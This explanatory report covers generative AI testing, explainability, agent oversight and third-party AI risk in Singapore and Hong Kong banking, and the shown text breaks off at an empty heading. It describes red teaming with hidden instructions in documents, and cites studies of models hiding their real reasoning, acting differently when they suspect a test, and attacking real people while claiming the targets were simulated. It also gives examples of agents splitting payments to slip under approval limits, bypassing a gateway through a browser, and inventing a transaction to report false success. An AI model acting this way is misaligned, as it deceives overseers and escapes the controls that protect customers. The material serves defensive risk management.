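The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how banks in Singapore approach testing and explaining generative AI. Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan, began work on it with MAS and the consultancy Accenture in January 2024. They drew on more than 30 uses of generative AI in their own organisations. The text is dated May 2025, but the association published it on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia, so parts of it were already becoming outdated when most readers first saw it.

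The banks identified 14 common risks and covered ten of them. They left data leaks, suppliers' accountability, intellectual property and the location of data to others. For the ten, they proposed nine "guardrails" and rated how hard each is to put in place.

| Guardrail | What it involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and training | Policies, an inventory, risk ratings and staff training | Moderate |
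| Filtering and control | Instructions, settings and checks on inputs and outputs | Lower |
| Customised model design | Further training on chosen examples, or adding a document search | Higher |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Moderate |
| Prompt design | Templates, worked examples and constraints | Lower |
| Monitoring and validation | Tests before release and measurement afterwards | Moderate |
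| Human review | People check a sample of outputs, or all of them | Moderate |
| User feedback | Users report bad answers | Lower |
| Transparency and consent | Notices that AI produced the content and may be wrong | Lower |

A simple internal tool may need only a few of the cheaper guardrails, while a complex one that deals with customers may need all nine. The association adds that a bank should not deploy a tool if the necessary guardrails would cost more than the tool is worth. This rule is useful because a project's sponsors tend to count the staff hours it will save and forget the hours needed to check it.

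The difficulty ratings measure only effort, and the association gives no figures for how much any guardrail reduces errors. It also leaves each bank to set its own pass marks for tests, so two banks could both follow the handbook and accept very different error rates. The association has since produced a companion guide on validation to help firms assess whether their guardrails are effective, as described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *AI & Data Management*. The guide complements the guidelines that MAS issued in October 2026.

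### Test sets and graders

Testing starts with a set of questions whose correct answers the bank already knows. The Association of Banks in Singapore calls this a "golden dataset" and advises banks to keep expanding it. For the deposit chatbot, staff might collect 500 real questions, remove customers' names, and use the current terms and conditions to write the correct answer to each.

Banks can also use public test sets, which are convenient for comparing suppliers. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) tests financial research with 537 expert-written questions in nine categories, ranging from finding a figure to building a financial model. The systems tested could search the web and American companies' regulatory filings. The best model, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $3.79 per question. Models have improved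 a great deal since then, so the score should not guide a purchase today. The effort behind the test is more instructive, since experts had to write and review every question. Even a perfect score on American filings would not show that a model can explain a Singapore bank's deposit terms.

Somebody then has to grade the answers. If a person needs three minutes for each, 500 answers take 25 hours, which is practical once but not after every change to a prompt. Human graders also need written criteria for deciding, for example, whether an answer that gives the right fee but omits an exception counts as correct. It helps to have two people grade the same 50 answers independently. If they often disagree, the bank should fix the criteria before it trusts the score.

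Many developers therefore use a second language model as the grader. The association suggests a similar tool for checking answers in live use, and would allow the same model to write and check an answer, depending on cost and performance. Using the same model is cheaper, but a model that got a clause wrong when answering may well make the same mistake when checking.

A grading model has its own error rates, and these can distort the result badly when mistakes are rare. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 2% of the right ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.56% of all answers, so the chatbot looks nearly twice as bad as it is. The bank can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

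true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (3.56% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 2%, the correct error rate. But if the grader's false-alarm rate is really 1%, the same flags imply an error rate of 3.2%. People therefore have to grade many answers themselves, including some that the grader passed, to find out how reliable it is.

Automatic measures of similarity cost less but are weaker. The association proposes measuring how close a summary is in meaning to its source, and regenerating answers that differ too much. That should catch a summary of the wrong document but, like the word-matching scores in Hong Kong's sandbox, it may miss a small error that matters. The association also suggests a limit on "perplexity", which measures how unpredictable a piece of text is to a model. A false statement can be predictable enough to pass such a limit,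 and the association itself lists overconfidence among the risks of generative AI.

### What ten errors in 500 mean

Suppose human graders check the deposit chatbot's 500 test answers and find ten wrong, an error rate of 2%. The true rate could be somewhat lower or higher, because another 500 questions of the same kind might have produced seven errors or 14. The Wilson interval, a standard method for rare events, gives a 95% range of about 1.1% to 3.6%. If the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, the bank should expect roughly 1,100 to 3,600 wrong ones.

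Asking more questions narrows the range slowly, and it takes about four times as many to halve it. With 40 errors in 2,000 answers, the error rate is still 2%, and the range is about 1.5% to 2.7%.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask, which is often untrue. Suppose 400 of the 500 questions were simple ones about branch hours and balances, and the chatbot got two wrong (0.5%). The other 100 were about fees and penalties, and it got eight wrong (8%). If half of customers' questions turn out to be about fees and penalties, the overall error rate will be 4.25%, or 4,250 errors a month, which is well outside the original range even though the chatbot has not changed.

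The range also applies only to the version the bank tested, so a test run in February does not cover an update the supplier makes in March. The new version will often be better on average, but it may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. The bank should rerun the same questions and check which answers changed, as well as the total score.

The total number of errors also doesn't show how serious they are. Telling 1,000 people that a branch closes half an hour later than it does is a nuisance, but wrongly telling 50 people that they can break a deposit without a penalty could lose them money and damage the bank's reputation. It makes sense to set a separate limit for errors that can cause a loss, and to test a higher proportion of questions that could lead to them than customers actually ask.

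### Attacks, filters and monitoring

Banks also need red teaming, because ordinary questions do not show how the system responds to an attack. Testers might ask for another customer's balance, or hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot will read. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends red teaming before release and periodically afterwards, often with people who did not build the system. It also suggests using a language model to generate large numbers of attacks.

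The bank has to interpret these results differently from the 2% above. If three attacks out of 1,000 succeed, it cannot conclude that real attackers will succeed 0.3% of the time, because they will repeat the three that work. Each successful attack reveals a fault that the bank needs to fix. If no attack succeeds, the test shows only that these testers did not find a way in.

Filters limit the damage from faults that remain. An input filter can reject questions outside the chatbot's purpose, and an output filter can block an answer, prompt the model for another or add a warning. Some filters search for fixed phrases, while others use a second model to assess the text. Suppose the deposit chatbot has an output filter that stops 70% of wrong answers. Of 2,000 wrong answers a month, 600 still reach customers. If the filter also blocks 5% of the 98,000 correct answers, another 4,900 customers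 will have to ask again or call the bank. A stricter setting would let fewer wrong answers through but block more correct ones, so the bank has to decide how to balance the two.

The association wants banks to measure performance continuously or at intervals after release, and to have a plan for bad results, such as returning to an older version or to manual work. Suppose staff read 200 of the chatbot's answers each week. At an error rate of 2%, they should find about four mistakes. If the bank investigates whenever they find ten or more, it will have a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. If an update raises the error rate to 6%, the bank has about a three in four chance of noticing in the first week. By the end of that week, customers will have received about 1,400 wrong answers.

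Feedback buttons are a useful supplement, but they mostly catch errors that users can recognise. A customer who believes a wrong answer about penalties has no reason to report it, at least until the bank charges the penalty.

### Three kinds of explanation

Supervisors across Asia want AI to be explainable, but "explainable" can mean that a customer can learn why the bank refused a loan, that a validator can understand how the model works, or that the model can write out reasons for its answer. Generative AI does much better at some of these than at others.

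**Explaining a decision to a customer.** A customer who is refused a loan needs to know which facts counted against the application and what could change the result. A bank can provide this if generative AI does not make the decision. For example, if a scorecard rejects an application because repayments would take 55% of the applicant's income, a language model can turn that reason into a readable letter. An employee or a simple program can then check that the letter gives the same reason and figure.

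If a language model reads the whole file and recommends a refusal, the bank cannot look up how much each fact counted, but it can experiment. Staff could take 200 refused applications, change only "self-employed" to "salaried", and run them again. They should also rerun the unchanged files, because some answers will vary by chance. If the model now recommends approval for 60 of the altered files and ten of the unchanged ones, employment status clearly affects its recommendations. The same method can help explain the recommendation for one customer, though it takes many runs and may miss combinations of facts. For decisions as important as credit, it is probably better to have the model extract facts from the documents and let a conventional scorecard decide.

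A large language model has billions of weights, and a validator could not learn why the model misread a clause by reading them. The Association of Banks in Singapore described training data and model explainability as "beyond the current scope of control for banks" and focused on use and outputs instead.

This is hard to reconcile with MAS's draft guidelines, which tied explainability to materiality. A bank cannot simply tell an inspector that it is unable to apply an expected control, but it can offer substitutes, such as sensitivity tests, links from each answer to its source, and a clear account of where the system fails. These explain the application's behaviour fairly well but say very little about how the model works. They should be enough for a tool that drafts internal notes. If a highly material use needs more, the bank should choose a simpler model.

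Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it often reads like a careful employee's file note. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described this text as an opportunity to catch models that intend to misbehave. The text can be useful for that purpose even if it is revealing only some of the time, but an explanation given to a customer or validator has to be accurate every time.

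Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models accurately state their reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A bank's model could similarly approve a loan because a note in the file says the applicant is a director's nephew, but cite only the applicant's steady income.

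Those models are old by now, but newer ones have a related problem. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a security test in which an Anthropic model had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. When they recreated the situation, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A bank therefore learns little by asking a model whether it would mislead a customer.

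A model's stated reasoning can still be useful. The Association of Banks in Singapore recommends prompting models to work in steps because this can make answers more accurate, and a reviewer reading the steps may spot a mistake. But a bank should not record the stated reasoning as the explanation for a decision unless it has confirmed by experiment that the stated factors changed the result.

### Models that suspect a test

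Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

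A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, so the figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from sensitivity to it. Anthropic's audits came closer to measuring sensitivity. Investigators examined the model's internal states and, in 43% of transcripts, found signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The share for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. However, cheema points out that Anthropic published almost nothing on how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

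A chatbot's ability to detect that it is being tested probably matters little when a bank tests it with questions about deposit fees. Detecting the test might lead the chatbot to check its sources more carefully, but it would not help a chatbot that cannot find the correct fee. The problem is more serious for tests of conduct, such as whether an investment chatbot will push funds that pay the bank a higher commission. The chatbot might give balanced advice in an artificial scenario and less balanced advice to a real customer, so a pass in such a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

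Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. If a chatbot reveals a customer's balance during red teaming, the bank should record a leak even if the chatbot reasoned that it was probably being tested, because it may also mistake a conversation with a real customer for a test.

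Banks can make their tests harder to recognise by using masked versions of real conversations, including spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and by running them through the software customers use. They can also compare error rates in testing and live use. Suppose reviewers find errors in 10 of 500 test answers and 25 of 500 live answers. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but customers may have asked harder questions. To check, the bank can put the 500 live questions through the test system, using the same model version and documents. If the error rate is still about 5%, the original test questions were too easy. If it falls to 2%, something about the test setting is changing the answers, and the bank should rely on its live monitoring until it finds out what.

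## AI agents: authority to act and human oversight

If a chatbot misstates the penalty for breaking a fixed deposit, the customer can check the answer before she acts on it. An AI agent with access to her account could itself break the deposit by mistake, and somebody would then have to reverse the transaction, if that were still possible. A bank therefore has to decide what an agent may do, as well as test how often it is right. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes this as a problem of execution risk as much as model risk.

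### Compounding errors and limited permissions

Agents usually work in many steps. To pay a supplier, an agent might have to find the invoice, match it to an order, look up the account number and so on. If there are 20 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, then all 20 succeed in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). Nearly one payment in five would go wrong, even though each step looks reliable when tested separately. To complete 99% of payments correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

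Failures at different steps are rarely fully independent. If the agent checks its work after each step and corrects 90% of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 98% of 20-step payments succeed. But if it picks the wrong supplier at step two, it may carry out the remaining 18 steps correctly and still pay the wrong company. A bank should therefore test whole tasks as well as single steps.

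A bank can also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes by restricting what the agent may do. Suppose two agents each make 2,000 payments a day. The first gets 99.9% of them right and may pay anyone any amount. It makes about two mistakes a day, but a single one could send S$5 million to a fraudster. The second gets only 99% right, but the bank's software lets it pay only approved suppliers, and no more than S$500 at a time. Its mistakes, about 20 a day, can cost at most about S$10,000 in total, and the bank can ask the suppliers for refunds.

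An agent's permissions are also easier to inspect than its accuracy. An inspector can read a payment limit in the system's settings and try to exceed it, but estimating a low error rate takes thousands of trials.

### MAS's checkpoint before each action

On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper under the BuildFin.ai initiative. "Runtime" means while the system is operating. The paper's central idea is a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent submits its proposal in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.

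Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four components that process this record. The table applies them to an invented case in which a company's treasury agent proposes to pay a supplier S$48,000.

| Component | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check | Confirms that the company's own treasury agent made the request |
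| Controls repository | Holds the rules, drawn from policies, regulation, product terms and the user's mandate | Supplies a limit of S$50,000 per payment and a list of approved suppliers |
| Disposition engine | Applies the rules and chooses an outcome | Executes the payment if the supplier is on the list |
| Audit log | Keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed | Stores the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome |

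The disposition engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. The company might escalate a payment to a new supplier, deny one to a sanctioned business, and observe one that is within the limits but arrives at three in the morning.

These checks are better at establishing whether the agent had authority to make a payment than whether the payment is correct. If the agent misreads an invoice for S$4,800 as S$48,000, the payment is still under the limit and goes to an approved supplier. To catch the mistake, the company would need a rule that compares the amount with the original order. An agent could also split a payment of S$120,000 into three of S$40,000, none of which would need a person's approval. The rules therefore need to limit daily totals as well as single payments.

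Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. Either the agent itself produces the record before each action, or a gateway intercepts the requests that the agent sends to other software. The gateway is probably safer for payments because it works from the actual instruction, while the agent's own record may be wrong in the same way as a model's stated reasoning. But a gateway can only check requests that pass through it. An agent that uses a web browser the way a person does could bypass the gateway and reach a payment page, unless the bank closes that route.

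Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife supplied examples of how they use the framework. Their agents make routine payments, review documents for compliance staff and draft material for clients. The examples, like the MindForge case studies, are the firms' accounts of their own systems. Better evidence would be a count of the wrong actions the checkpoint stopped and the correct ones it delayed.

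SAFR has no legal force, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate future guidance. An inspector therefore cannot fault a bank merely for having no disposition engine. But MAS's guidelines of October 2026 do cover agents, so an inspector can ask how the bank stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and the bank can use SAFR to answer. Firms will have run pilots of SAFR by the time MAS holds its 2027 consultation on agents, and MAS will very probably take what they learned into account.

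### Singapore's framework for agents in every sector

Six months before SAFR, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance for any organisation that uses agents. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

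IMDA distinguishes what an agent is permitted to do (its "action-space") from how freely it decides when and how to do it (its autonomy). A payment agent that follows a fixed procedure has little autonomy but can do a lot of harm, more than a research agent that plans its own work but can only read public documents. IMDA advises organisations to give an agent only the tools and data that its task requires, and to consider whether its actions can be reversed.

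IMDA also recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk who can approve payments of up to S$10,000 should not be able to set up an agent that approves S$50,000. The rule is harder to apply when one agent serves both the clerk and the finance director. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems poorly handle both shared agents and agents that create other agents. In the meantime, it advises organisations to record who an agent is acting for each time it acts.

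SAFR is narrower than IMDA's framework but more exact. A bank could use IMDA's framework to decide whether an agent should make payments at all, how to test it and how gradually to introduce it. It could then use SAFR to check each payment. Both cover when a person should approve an action. IMDA suggests requiring approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and for any others the user chooses.

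IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every payment, which would defeat the purpose of a payment agent. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agents' work is impractical at scale, and elsewhere mentions approval only for payments above a set amount. The organisation has to choose that amount, which determines how many payments people have to approve.

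### How many actions people can check

Suppose a bank's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Approving them all would take 100 hours a day, more than 12 people could do in eight hours without a break, so the bank might save little by using the agent.

The bank can reduce the work of oversight by requiring approval only for actions that its rules escalate, having someone with the power to stop the agent watch it, or reviewing a sample of actions afterwards. The table is based on an assumed error rate of 1%, or 20 wrong actions a day.

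| Form of oversight | Staff time a day | Effect on the 20 wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 100 hours | Staff can stop all 20, if they notice them |
| Approve the 5% that the rules escalate | 5 hours | Staff can stop only those that the rules escalate |
| Watch, with power to stop | 8 hours | The watcher may stop a run of errors, but rarely a single one |
| Review 100 actions at random afterwards | 5 hours | Staff find about one, after it has taken effect |

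An agent that takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day takes one every 14 seconds, so a person monitoring it cannot read them all and has to rely on alerts. If a fault makes the agent pay every invoice twice, and the person takes ten minutes to notice and stop it, about 40 actions will have gone through. The bank can allow more time by holding payments for half an hour. That works for supplier invoices but not for a customer waiting at a shop counter.

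Reviewing actions afterwards cannot prevent the first loss, but it can reveal errors that no rule or alert would have flagged. If staff check 100 actions a day, after 20 working days they will have checked 2,000 and found about 20 errors, enough to estimate the error rate roughly and look for common causes. Most banks will probably need to combine approval for large or unusual payments, a way to stop the agent quickly, and review of a random sample of the remaining actions.

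Inspectors should pay particular attention to who can change the escalation rules and whether anyone reviews the changes. If the bank escalates 20% of actions instead of 5%, the work rises from 5 to 20 hours a day, so a manager who is short of staff has a reason to loosen the rules.

### When people approve too readily

These calculations assume that people examine what they approve. IMDA warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has performed reliably in the past.

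Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

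The study was small, and reading mammograms is different from approving payments. But the radiologists were trained for the task, and even the best of them were often misled. A bank employee who checks 160 payments a day, nearly all of them correct, will probably not do much better.

If reviewers notice only half of the 20 wrong actions, the bank spends 100 hours a day on review and still lets ten errors through. A person has approved each of those ten, so an investigator may assume that somebody checked it properly.

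IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether human oversight works. These audits need to look at more than the share of requests that staff approve, because if 99% of an agent's actions are correct, careful reviewers will approve about 99% of them and careless reviewers will approve 100%.

A better method is to plant errors. Airport security services do this by showing screeners fake images of weapons in bags. A bank could insert 50 wrong payments into the queue over a month and block its software from executing them. If staff approve 20 of the 50, they are catching 60% of such errors, and the bank can judge whether that is enough for the sums involved.

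An agent's work is harder to review when the agent conceals a failure. Suppose an agent has to reconcile two sets of accounts that differ by S$3,000. If it cannot find the missing transaction, it could invent one and report that the accounts match. An employee who reviewed only the result would see nothing wrong.

The bank should therefore check the agent's work against records that the agent cannot change, such as a statement obtained directly from the other bank. The agent also should not have permission to edit the log of its own actions.

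### The HKMA's refusal to blame the machine

Speaking about AI agents that go wrong, Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money-laundering, told the Asian Financial Forum in January 2026 that if the HKMA finds problems with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused them (The Standard, 2026). This extends the HKMA's 2019 position of "no black-box excuse" to systems that sometimes make the decisions.

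The statement concerns failed controls, so it does not treat every mistake by an agent as a breach. Similarly, supervisors do not usually punish a bank for every mistake its employees make. A bank has a reasonable defence if it limited its agent's authority, tested the agent and noticed the error quickly. The model's unpredictability is not a reasonable defence for a bank that gave the agent unlimited access to its payment system.

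Banks have good reason to listen to the head of enforcement, even though a conference remark is not a rule. Chan also urged them to move fast, saying that "standing still is definitely not an option". They therefore have to adopt agents quickly and answer for the consequences. A manager from BOC Hong Kong said at the same forum that agents save time but increase the need for staff who understand how the models work. A bank that cannot find such staff should probably adopt agents more slowly, even if the HKMA wants it to move faster.

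### When a customer's agent pays the wrong person

The HKMA's position is fairly easy to apply when the bank runs the agent, but responsibility is much harder to assign when the agent belongs to a customer. Tan (2026), in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, reported that many financial institutions do not yet have terms or channels for such agents, and that some customers give agents their login details.

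Suppose a woman in Singapore asks her personal agent to pay her kitchen contractor S$4,800. The agent copies an account number from an old email, and the money goes to a stranger, who withdraws it the same day.

Whether she authorised the payment depends partly on how the agent reached her account. If it used her login, the bank saw an ordinary payment by its customer. Under MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, a payment is unauthorised if someone makes it without the user's knowledge and consent. She can argue that she consented only to a payment to her contractor, but the bank has the stronger case. It can reply that she gave the agent the means to pay anyone, and that the same guidelines tell customers not to disclose their access codes.

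MAS intends to give banks better information about AI agents through a "Know Your Agent" protocol in SAFR's next phase. According to Goh (2026) in *The Straits Times*, a bank will be able to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. The bank can then set its own terms and give the agent a separate, secure channel.

Under such a system, who bears the loss would depend largely on the wording of the mandate. If the customer had authorised S$4,800 to the contractor's account number, the bank would have had the information to stop the payment and would struggle to refuse a refund. If she had authorised "household bills up to S$5,000 a month", the mistaken payment would have been within the agent's authority, and she would probably bear the loss at first. The narrow mandate protects her better, but she would have to find the account number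 herself, which is most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

She could try to recover the money from the stranger, the bank or the agent's developer. The stranger has to return money he received by mistake, but she may not find him, or he may have spent it. The bank should make reasonable efforts to recover a payment sent to the wrong person, but this does not oblige it to pay her if it fails. The developer may have limited its liability in its terms of use. If it has no financial licence, MAS cannot inspect it or order it to improve its controls.

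No rule written for AI clearly settles the matter. MAS's AI guidelines cover the AI that financial institutions use, not their customers' assistants. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework makes banks and telecommunications companies pay for certain phishing losses, but nobody tricked this customer into revealing her password. That leaves the payment guidelines, her contracts and the general law on mistaken payments. Ang and Samynathan describe liability for agents' autonomous actions as legally uncertain. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned in a joint advisory on 6 November that users may be liable for what their agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

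Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's Parliament on 4 November that trust in agents depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported that the government may eventually consider a national registry of agents. A registry or the "Know Your Agent" protocol could establish an agent's identity and authority, but neither would determine who pays for its mistakes.

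Two weeks later Gan Kim Yong announced the National AI Mission on safe agentic transactions. *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026) reports his view that agents must operate within defined authority and limits, and that institutions and enterprises remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf. This covers a company's treasury agent well but does not settle the kitchen case, where the agent acted for a private individual.

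Under the mission, Singapore will test agents in controlled settings and examine common approaches to identity, authority and accountability. The Future of Finance Institute will set up an "Agentic Money Sandbox", where financial institutions can try out agents that pay with digital money within defined limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026). The first uses will be in company treasuries and payment services.

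One idea for these trials is to build conditions into the transaction. The bank could have released the S$4,800 only if the receiving account belonged to the named contractor, which would have prevented the loss. Conditions work less well for facts that software cannot easily check, such as whether the contractor finished the kitchen properly.

For the losses that remain, MAS could require banks to refund customers first and then claim against the agent's developer. Banks would then have a strong reason to reject unreliable agents, which they are better placed than customers to identify. But they might also refuse all personal agents to avoid the cost, and some customers would go back to sharing their passwords.

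## Third-party AI: responsibility without access

Most companies that build AI for banks have no financial licence, so a financial supervisor cannot inspect them as it inspects a bank. Supervisors instead hold the bank responsible for third-party AI, meaning AI that someone else builds, runs or supplies. The bank therefore has to answer for models whose inner workings it cannot examine and which it sometimes doesn't know it is using.

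### From outsourcing to third-party AI

The rule comes from the supervision of outsourcing. Banks have long paid contractors to process data and answer customers' calls, and MAS issued guidelines on this in 2004. In 2005 the Joint Forum, a group of international banking, securities and insurance supervisors, set out the principle that outsourcing should not weaken a firm's ability to meet its obligations or impede supervision. Without this principle, a bank could escape a rule by hiring a company that the supervisor cannot inspect.

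Outsourcing usually means ongoing work that a firm could do itself but has handed to a provider. A software subscription or a data feed may fall outside this definition. In March 2026 MAS proposed new guidelines that would replace those on outsourcing and cover nearly all third-party services, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS seeks feedback on proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The exemptions would include cleaning, gardening and public utilities. Two binding notices on outsourcing by banks would remain in force, according to CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management*.

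MAS's AI guidelines of October 2026 apply the same principle to AI. According to CNA, a firm is responsible for any AI used in its services, even if it is "developed, operated or provided by third parties". This wording covers cases where one company trains a model, another runs it on its computers, and a third sells the finished product to the bank.

The draft placed the detailed expectations for third-party AI among the life cycle controls. If MAS kept them there, they apply from October 2028.

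### One payslip, four companies

Suppose a bank in Singapore subscribes to a program that reads loan applicants' payslips and fills in their income. The program's vendor sends each payslip to a language model that an American developer trained and a cloud provider hosts. The bank has a contract only with the vendor. The developer then updates the model, and the new version sometimes mistakes a weekly wage for a monthly one. An applicant who earns S$800 a week, or about S$3,470 a month, now appears to earn S$800 a month, and the bank refuses her a loan.

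| Company | What the bank can see | What it can test | What it can contract for | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | The program's settings and outputs | The whole program, on real payslips | Notice of changes, audit rights, performance guarantees | Its own use of the program |
| Cloud provider | Security certificates and outage reports | Little beyond speed and availability | Only what the vendor can obtain for it | Nothing directly; it can ask the vendor to move |
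| Model developer | Published reports and release notes | The model alone, if the bank buys separate access | Only what the vendor and cloud provider can obtain for it | Nothing directly; it can ask the vendor for another version |

The bank knows least about the company where the fault began. Its staff can compare the payslip with the wrong figure but cannot tell whether the error came from the model, the vendor's instructions to the model or a poor scan, and the vendor may not know either. A bank that rents a model directly from a cloud provider has fewer companies between it and the developer, but it still cannot inspect the developer's work.

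MAS's March proposal would extend the bank's duties along this chain, at least for important services. Rahmat Lim reports that the bank should, where possible, ensure that the vendor gives it written notice before engaging a material subcontractor. The bank should also take reasonable steps, on a "best effort basis", to hold such subcontractors to similar standards. That qualification is realistic because a small vendor cannot dictate terms to a developer with millions of customers.

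The proposal also covers "pass-through" subcontracting, in which a supplier passes all or most of the work to another company. A vendor that does little more than forward payslips to someone else's model might well fit this description. The bank would then have to assess the extra risk, reduce it and keep effective oversight, even though it has no contract with the company doing most of the work.

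### Substitutes for access

A bank can start with the reports developers publish about their models. These often describe a model's capabilities, known weaknesses and how the developer tested it for dangerous behaviour. They help a bank reject an unsuitable model, but they rarely cover a task as narrow as reading Singapore payslips. The developer also chooses which results to publish.

Under MAS's draft, firms would request evidence that their suppliers' AI controls matched the risk and were properly reviewed, according to Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry*. A bank's vendor can show how it approves its own updates but probably not how the developer chose the training data, so its evidence is limited where the bank's own knowledge is also limited.

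Under the draft, as described in CNPLaw's *Evolving regulatory expectations for AI risk management for financial institutions*, supplier agreements should include audit rights, performance guarantees and notice of new AI features. But an audit of the vendor does not cover the developer, and suppliers commonly cap their liability. Suppose the vendor charges S$60,000 a year and caps its liability at that amount. If the payslip error affects 600 applicants and each case costs S$150 to review, the bank spends S$90,000 before it compensates anyone.

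According to Sanganeria, the draft expected firms to test third-party AI on their own data and to do "compensatory testing" where a supplier disclosed too little. The bank in the example could keep 300 payslips with known incomes and run them through the program every week. If 4% of applicants are paid weekly, about 12 of the payslips should be theirs. A model that misreads half of those would make about six errors, which the bank would easily notice.

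Rare documents are harder to cover with a random sample. If one payslip in 500 is in a foreign currency, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no such payslips. The bank should therefore add unusual payslips deliberately, but it can only add the kinds it has thought of.

ASIFMA's *Response to MAS Consultation Paper on Proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how MAS would define "inadequate" disclosure for commercial and open-source models. The question is fair because the developers of the leading models do not publish their full training data, so under a strict definition almost every large model would need compensatory testing. It is probably sensible for banks to assume that disclosure is incomplete and to decide how much to test based on the possible harm.

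**Fixed versions.** Many developers let customers keep using a particular version of a model, which would have delayed the payslip error until someone had tested the update, but in this chain the vendor chooses the version. Developers also retire old versions, sometimes within months, and a bank that waits until the last week may have to accept the new one untested. The cloud provider or the vendor can also change the filters and software around the model while its version stays the same.

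**Notice of changes.** Banks worry about getting too little information and about getting too much. ASIFMA complained that suppliers often change their AI products without notice, but it also feared a duty that would cover every vendor adding a minor AI feature. If 300 suppliers each send one notice a month and assessing each notice takes an employee 20 minutes, the work takes 1,200 hours a year. Most notices will be about trivial changes, so staff may stop reading them carefully.

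ASIFMA therefore wanted notification to focus on general-purpose AI providers that a firm contracts with directly. This would reduce the paperwork but would miss the payslip case, because the bank's contract is with the vendor. A better rule would require notice from any supplier whose AI affects an important decision, and would require the notice to name the underlying model and the new version.

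**Exit plans.** In its March proposal, MAS asks for plans that cover different plausible ways an arrangement might end. The bank might switch to another vendor or have staff read the payslips. If it receives 5,000 applications a month and each takes 12 minutes by hand, staff would need 1,000 hours a month, the work of just over six full-time employees. A second vendor is cheaper, but it may use the same model, and then switching would help if the first vendor went bankrupt but not if the model were at fault. The bank can check for this by running its 300 test payslips through both programs.

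### AI inside a supplier's own work

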